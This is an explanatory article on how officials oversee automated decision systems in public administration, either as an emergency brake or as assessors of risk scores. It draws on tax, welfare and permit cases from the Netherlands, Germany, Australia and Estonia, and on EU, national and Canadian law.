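# Human oversight of automated decisions in public administration: stopping errors or assessing risk profiles

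## Two roles for the official

Public authorities use software to make or prepare many decisions about people and firms, such as tax assessments, benefits, permits, fines, and choices about whom to inspect. An automated decision system is software that makes, proposes or informs such a decision, either by applying fixed rules or by statistical prediction. Human oversight is the work officials do to keep the system's results lawful and correct. This work varies widely between agencies. Some officials never see most of the decisions issued under their agency's name and step in only when something goes wrong, while others decide every case themselves and treat the software's estimate as one piece of evidence.

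### A tax return and a telephone call

The Dutch tax administration fills in much of a citizen's income tax return in advance, using data from employers and benefit agencies. The citizen checks the figures, corrects any errors and signs digitally. Software then decides most returns without an official's involvement. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) puts the share at about 90% of 11 million returns a year, based on a case van Eck studied in 2015 and 2016. Fraud-risk rules send the remaining tenth, roughly 1.1 million returns, to tax officials. If none of those rules applies to a return, the assessment goes out unless something else halts it. German tax law allows a similar procedure.

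A worker at a child-protection hotline in a US county, for example, listens to a caller's concerns about a child and sees a score estimating how much risk the child faces. The worker then has to decide whether the agency should follow up. In 2018, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described an arrangement like this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

The tax official can halt, correct or take over what the software does, but does not decide each case. This can be called the emergency-brake role. The hotline worker has the assessor role, deciding each case and using the software's risk profile as one piece of evidence. A risk profile is a score, category or set of flags that estimates how likely a person or case is to involve an outcome such as fraud or harm.

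The two roles differ in what happens if the official does nothing. A tax assessment goes out anyway, while a hotline call waits for a decision. The tax official has to find the few wrong assessments among millions of correct ones, most of which no official will ever open. The hotline worker sees every call and has to decide how much weight to give the risk score relative to what the caller has just said.

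### Rules, predictions and the room to choose

Rule-based software applies conditions that people have written beforehand. Dutch child benefit is a simple example. Parents of children under 18 are entitled to it, and the amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12. A programmer can turn those conditions into instructions, and the software needs little more than a date of birth to apply them. Someone who knows the law can check the result by working through the same steps by hand. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decided 77% of applications in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the software had flagged them as a possible fraud risk or because they involved another country and the database lacked the necessary data.

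No statute contains a comparable list of the signs of fraud or neglect, so developers use predictive software. They usually supply records of past cases and their outcomes, and the software identifies which combinations of characteristics tended to go with which outcome. It then compares a new case with those patterns. If an accurate model gives a family a 15% chance of harm, about 15 in every 100 families with similar records will come to harm. The worker cannot tell from the score whether this family is one of the 15, and a characteristic that raises the score need not be a cause of harm.

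Decisions also differ in how much discretion the law gives the official, meaning room to choose between outcomes or to weigh the circumstances of a case. Zouridis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a permit holder's breach of fire-safety rules is serious enough to revoke the permit. Two competent officials could reasonably disagree about this. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known, as with the amount of child benefit for a seven-year-old. Officials can still get the facts wrong, but they have nothing to weigh once they have them right.

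The type of software doesn't settle which role the official has; one has to look at who makes the decision. Many arrangements do pair rule-based software with bound decisions and an official who stops errors, and predictive software with discretion and an official who assesses risk profiles, but some in Denmark don't. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) covers four areas of Danish administration, including a property valuation system that was still being introduced. The system uses machine learning trained on examples with known answers, in an area with about 1.7 million decisions a year, and issues most of those decisions without an official. In the programme that helps people return to work after long illness, the software is rule-based, yet officials handle every case and talk to the people concerned.

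### What the software leaves to officials

*The agency of algorithms* (Peeters, 2020) reviews 63 publications on algorithms in the public sector. It examines how a system's design affects transparency, meaning whether people can check the data and trace the steps to a result, and how much discretion officials have left.

Peeters distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithmic predictions. An algorithmic decision settles a citizen's status, such as whether they are entitled to a benefit or how much tax they owe. Agencies mostly automate routine work this way. Transparency and discretion then move to the people who design and manage the system, who can see how it works and change it. Officials who process routine cases on a screen can see little of how it works and have little discretion.

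An algorithmic prediction picks out individuals from a larger group because their characteristics suggest a heightened risk. A court, tax office or child-protection agency still has to decide what to do with the prediction, so frontline officials generally keep a good deal of discretion. But they can see little of how the prediction was made, because the software processes more data than a person can read and finds patterns that are hard to put into words. With machine learning, even the designers may struggle to explain a result, because the software partly determines what counts as relevant in their place.

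So the hotline worker is free to disagree with a score but has few ways to find out where it came from. The tax official could in principle trace the rule behind an assessment, yet has little say over it. Peeters drew these tendencies from other people's studies, many of them about policing and criminal justice, and the "high" and "low" ratings in the review are judgements, not measurements. The tendencies are still a good guide to what an official will probably lack in each role.

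Peeters adds that the number of organisations a decision passes through also matters in practice. Dutch child benefit begins when a municipality registers a birth. The Social Insurance Bank uses the registration to prepare an application, and another authority uses the resulting decision to calculate a means-tested supplement. An official at the end of this chain may have full authority over the supplement but no way to check the birth record or the benefit decision behind it.

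The review's main warning is that officials may not use the powers they have. An override is an official's decision to depart from what the software decided or recommended. Designers can provide a button for this, but Peeters found many signs that officials leave such options unused because they misread the output, trust it too much or find it easier to go along. But Canadian correctional workers sometimes overruled a prediction and relied on their own expertise. Whether an official counts as an assessor therefore depends partly on what that official does in practice, and a job description is weak evidence of that.

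### From street level to system level

Before agencies placed discretion with their system designers, it lay with the officials who dealt directly with citizens. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described this as street-level bureaucracy. Such officials also decide how the rules apply, and they have to make choices because they never have enough time or money for the caseload. Zouridis and colleagues recall how wide those choices were in the Netherlands up to the 1980s, when many policy areas had almost no detailed rules and no independent administrative judge reviewed the results. Officials followed office custom instead, and women students received smaller study grants because they were assumed to be able to sew their own clothes. The example suggests that human discretion is not a safeguard in itself.

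At first, computers did little more than print officials' decisions neatly. Later they supplied standard blocks of text for the reasons, and then algorithms worked out the decision itself. The official became a screen-level bureaucrat, who entered forms into the system and checked what it produced. Officials still had some discretion in how they read the form, and those who wanted a particular outcome could adjust the data they entered.

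During the 1990s agencies also automated the entry of forms, and with the internet citizens increasingly filled them in themselves. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis called the result system-level bureaucracy. In this kind of bureaucracy, the information system performs the core work and the human organisation is structured around it. The people who build and refine the system now have the most influence over decisions, although they never see an individual case. A programmer's interpretation of an ambiguous legal term applies to everyone.

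The same shift can happen with decisions that call for judgement. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), a comparative study of administrative law in Europe, the United States and China, uses the example of hospital waiting lists. An official ranking patients one at a time can give age or severity more weight in one case than in another. Before software can do the ranking, someone has to set those weights for every future patient. Ferrari Zumbini warns that the code may hide a political choice from public debate, and that the system may then apply that choice too rigidly to people whose circumstances nobody anticipated.

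The older kind of discretion may be harder to remove than this history suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff in system-level bureaucracies still had room for interpretation and choice, although managers and lawyers found it harder to see. Zouridis and colleagues also limit their claim to large agencies that produce decisions in bulk, such as tax and social security offices, and exclude police, courts, schools and social work. Their account fits the tax official well but the hotline worker only in part.

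An official who acts as an emergency brake and corrects one wrong assessment helps only one taxpayer. If the mistake is in the code, the software will repeat it until somebody changes the system, and the official who found it often has no power to do that.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about oversight uses three labels, which Peeters takes from Citron and Pasquale's 2014 discussion of military drones. With a human in the loop, the software selects a target and a person has to take the next step. With a human on the loop, the software follows its default course unless the person overrides it. With humans out of the loop, the software selects a target and acts, and nobody can override it.

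Roughly, the assessor is in the loop and the official with the emergency brake is on the loop, but the match is loose. Peeters illustrates "on the loop" with a tax office where software selects taxpayers and suggests what to do about them, and officials decide whether to follow the suggestion. If they really make that decision in each case, they are assessors in the sense used here. No single label fits the Dutch tax system. Software decides 90% of returns, and officials are out of the loop for these until someone objects, but they are in the loop for the 10% that the fraud rules set aside. A single label would also hide the system's most important feature, which is how cases are transferred from automated handling to an official. This transfer is called referral.

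Ferrari Zumbini classifies supervision by when it happens. People can test and approve a system before it goes into use, monitor it and intervene while it runs, or review its output before issuing the final decision. Officials who act as an emergency brake mainly supervise the system while it runs, and those who act as assessors mainly review its output. Agencies can combine all three kinds of supervision, and someone has to test the system whichever role the officials have.

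The two roles are best understood as the ends of a range, which Roehl and Crompvoets divide into steps. At one end, the software only presents data to an official. Further along, it suggests the next procedural step, then a decision, and at the other end it decides alone. Three of the four Danish systems they studied decide 70% to 80% of cases without an official. When a case is complex or essential data are missing, the software suggests a step for the official to carry out, and the case then returns to the software. An official who exercises discretion at that step acts as an assessor for part of a case that the software otherwise handles.

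A system's position on this range can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. If an official who is meant to assess risk profiles has no time to look beyond the score, the score becomes the default and the official intervenes only when something looks badly wrong. If referral rules send most cases to officials, a system in which they were meant only to stop errors becomes one in which they decide nearly everything.

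### Estonia's emergency brake

The term "emergency brake" already appears in the comparative literature. Ferrari Zumbini writes that Estonia encourages extensive automation but has "a sort of emergency brake". On this account, a human must intervene whenever the software cannot safeguard important values such as privacy, security or the correctness of the decision.

Nyman-Metcalf (2026) is more cautious in *Estonia*, the national report behind that passage, writing that court practice so far shows that human intervention "may be needed" when automated decision-making cannot protect such values. Estonia has no general statute on automated decisions, though the government plans to add general rules to its administrative procedure law. For now, separate laws authorise automation field by field. The Tax and Customs Board uses it to add firms to the VAT register, remove them and repay excess tax.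 The unemployment insurance fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and rejected applications automatically since February 2023. It is therefore safer to read the Estonian brake as a principle emerging from court cases than as a duty that binds every agency in the same way.

In a December 2022 case before the Tallinn Administrative Court, people challenging forestry decisions argued that AI could not exercise discretion. The authority replied that officials had set the criteria for the automated processing and controlled the results. The court noted that a case could move from the simplified procedure to a full one when some of its parameters were unclear. Because the full procedure includes human intervention, the court found that the claimants' rights could be protected.

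That reasoning depends on unclear cases being identified. Pilving's slides, *Automated decision-making*, describe an Estonian Supreme Court case about Päraküla in which they were not. The Environmental Board issued tens of thousands of forest-cutting permits a year through an automated "expert system", some within seconds. The disputed permits covered land in a green network, an area with its own environmental requirements. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting it, which left the Board with broad discretion. But nobody had programmed the system to consider those requirements, and the Supreme Court declared the permits unlawful. Without a rule about green networks, the system could not refer these cases to an official on that ground, so it processed decisions that needed judgement as if they were bound.

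### What accountability means

In 2007 Mark Bovens, one of the two scholars who named the system-level bureaucracy, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal ones, such as a damaged reputation. This meaning is more exact than the everyday one, since people who ask who is accountable for a wrong decision often mean little more than who is to blame. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because there may be nobody in a position to question the actor about it or act on the answers.

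## Choosing the role: how much judgement the decision needs and what the law allows

The Estonian Environmental Board made its mistake with the forest permits when it programmed its system, before any application came in. An agency can avoid this by working out how much judgement each step of a decision needs before it gives the official a role. Most decisions are made up of smaller ones, and a single decision can include both a step that needs only a date of birth and a step on which two careful officials would disagree, so classifying the whole decision as discretionary or not is too crude.

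### Sorting a decision into steps

The agency first lists every step from the event that opens a case to the letter that closes it, including steps so routine that nobody thinks of them as decisions, such as matching a name in two registers. It records the exact wording of the legal provision behind each step and uses it to mark the step as bound or as needing judgement, which the word "may" often signals. It then rechecks the bound steps for terms that require judgement, such as "reasonable" or "suitable". Software can then handle the bound steps, with an official as an emergency brake, while an official takes each step that needs judgement before the software continues.

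Take the decision to cancel a job seeker's income support in Australia. Since 2018 the country has enforced job seekers' duties, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies on a large and mostly automated computer system. People collect demerit points for tasks they miss without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their obligations at all, they enter a Penalty Zone. A first failure there costs a week's payment, a second costs two weeks', and a third ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and reapply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the office that handles complaints about federal agencies, describes how the third penalty comes about. Sorted into steps, it looks like this:

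| Step | What the law leaves open | Who should take it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person miss a compulsory task? | Nothing, once the facts are known | Software, with referral if the person disputes the record |
| Is this the third failure in the Penalty Zone? | Nothing: it is a count | Software, with an official as emergency brake |
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | What counts as reasonable | An official |
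| Is cancellation the right response for this person? | Whether to cancel at all (since April 2022) | An official |
| When can the person reapply? | Nothing: the wait is four weeks | Software, with an official as emergency brake |

Steps where the law leaves no discretion still need a person who can stop errors, because software can miscount. In April 2020 the employment department's IT staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

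The two middle steps are easy to confuse. An official decides whether someone had an excuse by looking at why they missed the task, but to decide whether cancellation is the right response, the official must also consider what it would achieve and how it would affect the person. In the Ombudsman's example, from the papers that accompanied the bill, a job seeker misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. They may have no excuse, but cancelling their payment could still be the wrong response. An official at either step does an assessor's work, although the evidence is a compliance record rather than a risk profile.

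### A discretion the software did not exercise

The fourth step was added in April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. Before then, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment.

The software did not change. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered the excuse and, if unconvinced, recorded the failure, which automatically triggered the cancellation. The system had no step at which officials could decide against cancelling, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that they did not consider whether to cancel on their own initiative either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their income support this way.

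The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) told the Ombudsman that it had drafted the amendment to reflect existing practice, so nobody planned to change any processes. The policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers, who did not consider how the new wording would affect automated cancellations, assumed that the policy team understood its implications. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. This is an investigator's opinion, not a court's judgment, but DEWR has since referred to "unlawful payment cancellation decisions" in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

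An official took part in every one of these cases, so checking only for a human in the loop would have missed the fault. Finding it requires comparing the list of steps with the wording of the statute, and repeating the comparison whenever the wording changes.

In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers to consider circumstances such as domestic violence or the risk of homelessness before any payment is reduced or cancelled for such failures. The department's secretary, Duggan (2026), writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under section 42AF(2) will stay on hold until these safeguards are in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027. DEWR announced that two other penalties restarted on 26 October 2026: cancellation for people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks,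 and suspension for refusing suitable work. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government to drop the plan because of unresolved legal concerns.

Australian law lets the department use computer programs to make social security decisions. The courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate a discretion until they have independent legal advice.

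### Judgement in vague terms, and judgement made early

The Australian Parliament made the discretion explicit. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of automated decisions in German law, discusses a less visible kind, using the phrase "prevailing public interest". If such an interest exists, the law may fix the outcome, making the decision legally bound, and a court can review the finding in full. Yet making the finding requires weighing one interest against another, which a 2018 German commentary cited in the survey described as beyond an algorithm's abilities. A language model can now produce an argued answer to such a question in seconds. This makes it more important to identify which decisions need judgement, because a fluent answer is not evidence that only one answer was possible.

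Conversely, a statute may grant discretion when the agency's internal rules already commit it to one outcome for that type of case, or when the facts leave only one lawful outcome, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat the internal rules as a borderline case for automation, and report that an automated decision may be lawful when only one lawful outcome remains.

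A simple way to check whether a step needs judgement is to give the same old files to several experienced officials, separately, and compare their answers. If they disagree widely, the step needs judgement, however the law classifies it. Agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because officials may share a bad habit. For example, the Dutch officials who gave women students smaller grants would presumably have agreed with one another.

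An agency can still automate a decision that depends on a vague term, but someone must first fix the term's meaning, as with the weights for the hospital waiting list. In another example from Ferrari Zumbini, a municipality that commissions an algorithm to plan bus routes has to choose between shorter journeys, lower costs and wider coverage. Moving a stop by 900 metres might improve the network as a whole but leave some residents worse off. If the municipality asks for one optimised plan, the supplier's technicians make that choice, perhaps without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests asking for several plans with different weightings, so that the authority chooses. A benefit agency could do something similar with a term like "reasonable excuse" by testing several draft definitions on past cases to see who would lose their payment under each.

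That gives the choice to the right people, but the definition will still miss circumstances nobody thought of. The country's law determines whether an agency may accept this or must keep an official available for such cases.

### What national laws allow without an official

Germany's general rule is among the strictest. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, introduced in 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is an authority's room to judge whether a legal condition is met, a judgement the courts review only in part. Few decisions qualify so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name the broadcasting fee notice and vehicle registration. An automated decision is unlawful but normally not void if it lacks the required legal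 basis, and it may be void if it called for discretion.

The German rule has wide exceptions. The tax and social security codes permit full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, a looser test that leaves more room for new technology. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 omits the ban on automating discretion and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and offer people advice and hearings by non-digital means. Section 35a doesn't cover software that only advises an official, and German law places few restrictions on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn, as Peeters does, that officials may simply go along with such advice, so the ban guarantees little beyond an official's involvement.

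Finland's rule applies to the parts of a case and comes closest to the sorting procedure above. Under the chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023 (Finlex, 2003), an authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered whatever does. The software must follow processing rules the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. People must be able to request a correction free of charge, except where the decision simply grants a request that affects nobody else. Software may not decide these correction requests. The authority must disclose in the decision letter that the decision was automatic.

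Under this rule, the Australian agencies could have automated the cancellation, but only after an official had considered both the excuse and whether cancelling was appropriate. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, sends any case that needs further investigation or individual assessment to an official and does not use machine learning for its automated decisions. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, PRH, software also drafts decisions that an official verifies and finalises. PRH classes this as assistance, not automated decision-making under the Act. On that classification, the Act's rules for automated decisions would not apply even if the official approved the drafts without reading them.

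Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act is much more open to automation. Under section 28, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or the authority may make it automatically. The section lists no forbidden decisions and makes no exception for discretion. The Act's other duties still apply, including those to investigate a case properly and give reasons. A Swedish agency that automates a judgement therefore has to ask whether its software can investigate and explain well enough to meet them.

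Italy takes the opposite course for AI. Law 132/2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support a decision, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. On Ferrari Zumbini's reading, an official must be able to examine every output before it becomes final and free to override it. This rules out the emergency-brake role for AI systems, even in bound decisions. But the law uses the EU's definition of AI, so it probably does not cover conventional software that only applies rules written by people. An Italian official who uses AI still works with weights and thresholds that the system's designers chose, which is why Ferrari Zumbini calls the discretion "dual".

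According to Ferrari Zumbini, a person in Austria can stop an automated procedure before it ends and ask for a human assessment. Spain's national statute does not exclude discretionary decisions from its definition of automated acts, but in 2021 the region of Aragon banned automated acts wherever the criteria are subjective.

English case law provides a similar protection. Public bodies may automate unless a specific rule forbids it, but a body with discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a fixed rule so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. The leading judgment is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The Board of Trade had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25 each, and British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because the Board had remained willing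 to listen to anyone with something new to say. The judgment suggests that an agency may code its policy into software, provided that an unusual argument can reach a person with the power to depart from the policy, so a web form without a field for such an argument would be hard to defend.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in addition to these national laws. It covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a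 law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on such laws, as Traficom does with Finland's 2023 legislation.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it much harder for an agency to argue that an official's signature is enough to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to banks. A person who had been refused credit wanted to know how SCHUFA had worked out the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the scoring company would have no duty to.

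How strongly a decision-maker relies on a score is a question of fact. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the finding of the German court that referred the case, which was that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment set no percentage. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that this weakens legal protection. A citizen may find it hard to prove how much a score influenced a decision, although it is fairly easy to establish whether a human took part.

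The objection has merit, but the old test was easy to satisfy with a signature. An agency can also find out how its officials use a score more easily than a customer can find out how a bank uses one, because the agency holds the records.

SCHUFA concerned private credit, but Article 22 binds public bodies too. If a welfare office calculates a fraud score and officials stop payments in nearly every case above a threshold, the score probably counts as the decision, even though an official signs each letter. The office then needs a law that authorises automated decisions of this kind and provides safeguards. It also has to explain how it arrived at the result. The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this explanation must describe, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If a separate analytics unit or another authority produces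 the score, these duties may fall on that body, even if it has never seen itself as a decision-maker.

A score used only to select which people's files an official will read is a harder case. An extra check may not affect anyone significantly, but one that freezes a family's payments for months very likely does. A separate EU directive applies to police and prosecutors in place of the GDPR.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such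 as the health records on which many disability benefits depend. A decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and any assessment of that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A routine signature is unlikely to be enough in the UK either. The rule against fettering discretion still applies, so a British agency can comply with data protection law and yet decide unlawfully.

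### Rules that follow the stakes

Other rules require human oversight according to how much harm a system could do, whether or not the decision involves discretion. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

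Article 14 does not require an official to decide each case. An agency could meet it with officials in either role, as long as they have these abilities and the oversight suits the risk. The Act also does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it probably excludes a system like Australia's, regardless of the harm the system does.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. It postponed the high-risk requirements for listed uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include Articles 14 and 26. Until then, an EU agency with a predictive system has to look to the GDPR and its national law.

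Canada's federal government ties the official's role more directly to the stakes of the decision. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in June 2025, a department fills in an impact assessment that places its system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. Software may decide without an official's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two upper levels people must take part at defined points and make the final decision. Canada can therefore require an official for a decision that has grave consequences but involves no discretion, where Germany would not, and may require none for a trivial discretionary decision.

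In the United States, Ferrari Zumbini contrasts the Biden administration's emphasis on human review with a radical reduction under President Trump. The emphasis did change, but federal agencies still have a duty to provide human oversight. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace its 2024 predecessor, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum leaves the form of oversight largely to the agency, so officials who set up a system get little help from it in sorting decisions by how much judgement they need.

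### Does discretion need a person?

Laws like section 35a treat discretion as a good reason to keep a human decision-maker. Reuben Binns defends a version of this view in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He appeals to individual justice, the idea that an authority should assess each person's case on its own merits, without generalising from others. Software generalises, either by applying the same rule to everyone in a category or by treating a person like similar past cases. Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement because only a person can give proper weight to a circumstance that the software's designers left out or its data do not record. He accepts that this may conflict with other kinds of fairness, such as consistency between similar cases.

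Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual judgements also rest on generalisations, often less explicit ones. An experienced benefits officer who finds an excuse unconvincing is comparing it with excuses heard before. But the officer can ask a further question, and the answer may include something that no earlier case contained. Binns's argument is most persuasive where officials have time to ask such questions.

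In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that critics wrongly compare software with an ideal official. Real officials get tired, forget things, anchor on the first number they see and differ from their colleagues, and groups of officials add errors of their own. Coglianese and Lai therefore treat human decision-making as another algorithm with known defects. In their view, an agency should ask which of the two performs better at the task in hand, and should not reject software for a flaw if its officials do worse. To use machine learning well, they add, the agency needs a goal it can state precisely and suitable data that represent the cases to come.

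Those conditions narrow the disagreement. Whether an applicant's income was below a limit has a correct answer, so an agency can count how often officials and software get it wrong. Coglianese and Lai's test works well for such questions, and a bad enough human record is a strong argument for automation. But an agency has no set of correct answers for whether cancelling a person's only income is an appropriate response to a missed appointment. It can only compare the software's decisions with those officials made before, so a low error rate would show only that the software reproduces their habits.

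Many decisions lie between these two. Deciding whether a job seeker is capable of meeting their obligations involves both a prediction, which the agency can check later, and a judgement about how much to demand of them. Software may well make the prediction better than a tired official, but that does not mean it should also make the judgement. An official who receives the software's estimate needs to know which of the two it covers.

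Discretion is therefore a good reason to keep an official at the step where an unforeseen fact could change the outcome, but not to keep software out of the entire decision. That official also needs the power to choose an outcome the software has not proposed. Ferrari Zumbini observes that it is hard to correct a machine's error and harder still to think of a better solution the machine never offered. An official whose screen offers only "excuse accepted" and "excuse rejected" will seldom look for another solution.

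## Setting up the emergency brake

Before an agency lets software decide cases alone, it has to choose what triggers a referral to an official, which official receives the case, what that official may do with it, and who may stop the whole system. These choices depend on one another. If the trigger refers half of all cases, the agency needs a large staff to handle them, and an official who may only correct single cases needs someone to report faulty rules to.

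German income tax is a useful example because the statute itself names the triggers and sets minimum conditions for them.

### How a German tax return reaches an official

Since 2017, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung, or AO) has allowed tax offices to assess tax by software alone, using the data they hold and what the taxpayer has declared. They may do so only if there is "no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials", in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation. Other sections of the Code specify what counts as a reason. Readers can trace how a return is handled under those sections in the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany* (2002), an official translation with amendments up to July 2017.

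The taxpayer files first. Under section 150(7), any return that could end in a fully automated assessment must have a field where taxpayers can enter information they think an official should handle. The law treats data sent in by employers and insurers as the taxpayer's own statements unless the taxpayer enters something different in a field provided for that purpose.

The return then goes through the risk management system, the Code's name for automated checks that assess whether a case needs further investigation. Section 88(5) requires officials to review every return the system sets aside. It also requires that "a sufficient number" of returns be selected at random for comprehensive review. If the return has not been diverted by then, the software issues the assessment. Tax offices normally give people a chance to comment before deciding against them, but section 91 lets the offices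 skip this step for automated decisions.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer list three ways for a return to reach an official: a flag from the risk management system, a random check, or a request by the taxpayer in the return. Section 88(5) adds a fourth by requiring that officials be able to select cases themselves. An official who notices that a local employer has misreported one person's wages could pull the other employees' returns, if there is a way to search for them before the software assesses them.

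### How many returns still reach one

German tax offices call the share of returns assessed without an official the *Autofallquote*. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament, gives it as 12.9% for 2022, 14.3% for 2023 and 16.7% for 2024. Five in six income tax returns reached an official in 2024, compared with about one in ten in the Dutch system in 2015.

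The federal government does not publish figures for individual states, but some states publish their own. Berlin's share rose from 4.35% in 2016 to 25.34% in 2024, according to the city finance department's answers in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025). Across Berlin's district offices, the 2024 share ranged from 19.78% in Zehlendorf to 32.92% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. Baden-Württemberg reached 15.93% in 2024, according to the Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), and 18% in 2025.

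All these offices work under the same federal statute, so it cannot explain the spread. A likely cause is the mix of taxpayers, since a salary that an employer has already reported is easier to check than rental income. New legislation also slows automation. Berlin's finance department lists about two dozen tax laws passed since 2016 that created extra manual work, at least for a time, and says that updating existing software for each change ties up staff who could otherwise extend it.

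Even when few tax returns are processed automatically, officials may spend little time on each one. Between 2022 and 2024, staffing in German tax offices fell from about 97,600 to 96,900 full-time equivalents, and nearly 6,900 posts were vacant at the end of that period. Professor Markus Heintzen argues that the constitutional principles of lawful and uniform taxation limit how far the state may cut tax staff and oblige it to evaluate the system. If an agency flags more cases than its officials can examine, it has to hire more people or narrow the criteria for flagging. Otherwise, officials will examine cases less closely.

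### Secret flags

Section 88(5) forbids publishing the details of a risk management system if publication could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew that the system ignored work expenses below a hypothetical threshold of €1,500, some would claim €1,490 every year.

The secrecy also covers instructions under section 88(3) on how thoroughly officials should investigate whole categories of cases. When the Bundestag was considering the reform, the trade union ver.di pointed out that such instructions can also determine which cases nobody checks. German tax offices have a general duty to establish the facts themselves, and the new wording lets them consider cost-effectiveness when they do. Brandt (2016), in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung durch den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*, a statement to the Bundestag's finance committee, classed this as a restriction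 of that duty.

A second group of objections concerns control, which Braun Binder's *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* (2020) names as the greatest challenge of using AI in these systems. The paper also notes that another section of the Fiscal Code makes it harder to investigate them through the GDPR's right of access. If a flag singled out people in one occupation without good reason, they would have trouble noticing it and more trouble proving it. Section 88(5) does not require the tax office to tell people why an official opened their return. Yet when the office selects someone at random to file early, section 149(4) requires it to state this in the order.

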